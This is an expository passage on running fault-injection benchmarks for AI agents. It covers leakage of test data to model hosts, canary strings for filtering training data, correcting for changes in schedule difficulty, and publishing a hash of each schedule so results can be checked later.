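Test runs can also leak the faults, because when an agent uses a model over the internet, the company hosting the model receives the altered tool results. The tester therefore needs an agreement that the company won't train on them. Cole and colleagues put an identifying string in every OWE-Bench task file and released trace so that developers can filter them out of training data, but this works only if developers choose to do so. Even if the faults stay secret, the underlying tasks may not be new. Zhan and colleagues built MedToolFault on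 public tasks and can't rule out that these were in the models' training data.

New schedules may differ in difficulty, so higher scores from one round to the next may come from easier faults. To correct for this, evaluators can run a few unchanged agents and scripts on both the old and the new schedule. If they all score about 6 points higher on the new schedule, a new agent's 8-point gain comes mostly from the easier schedule.

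If a test is secret, outsiders can't repeat it or check it for mistakes. This is a serious drawback, because a hidden fault may have no fair solution, or the grader may reject a valid one, and the developers who would notice can't see the test. People also have to trust that the tester treats every company alike. AgentSWE and OWE-Bench both publish their hidden cases, so other researchers can check the results, but future developers can also train on the cases.

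A reasonable compromise is to keep each schedule private while it is in use and publish it afterwards, with the traces and the grader. The tester can publish the injector's code from the start, with enough example faults for others to judge the method. Before the first run, the tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the schedule, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Once the schedule is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the tester didn't change the faults after seeing the results. Until then, an independent reviewer with access to the faults can run the known solutions and check that each fault is fair.
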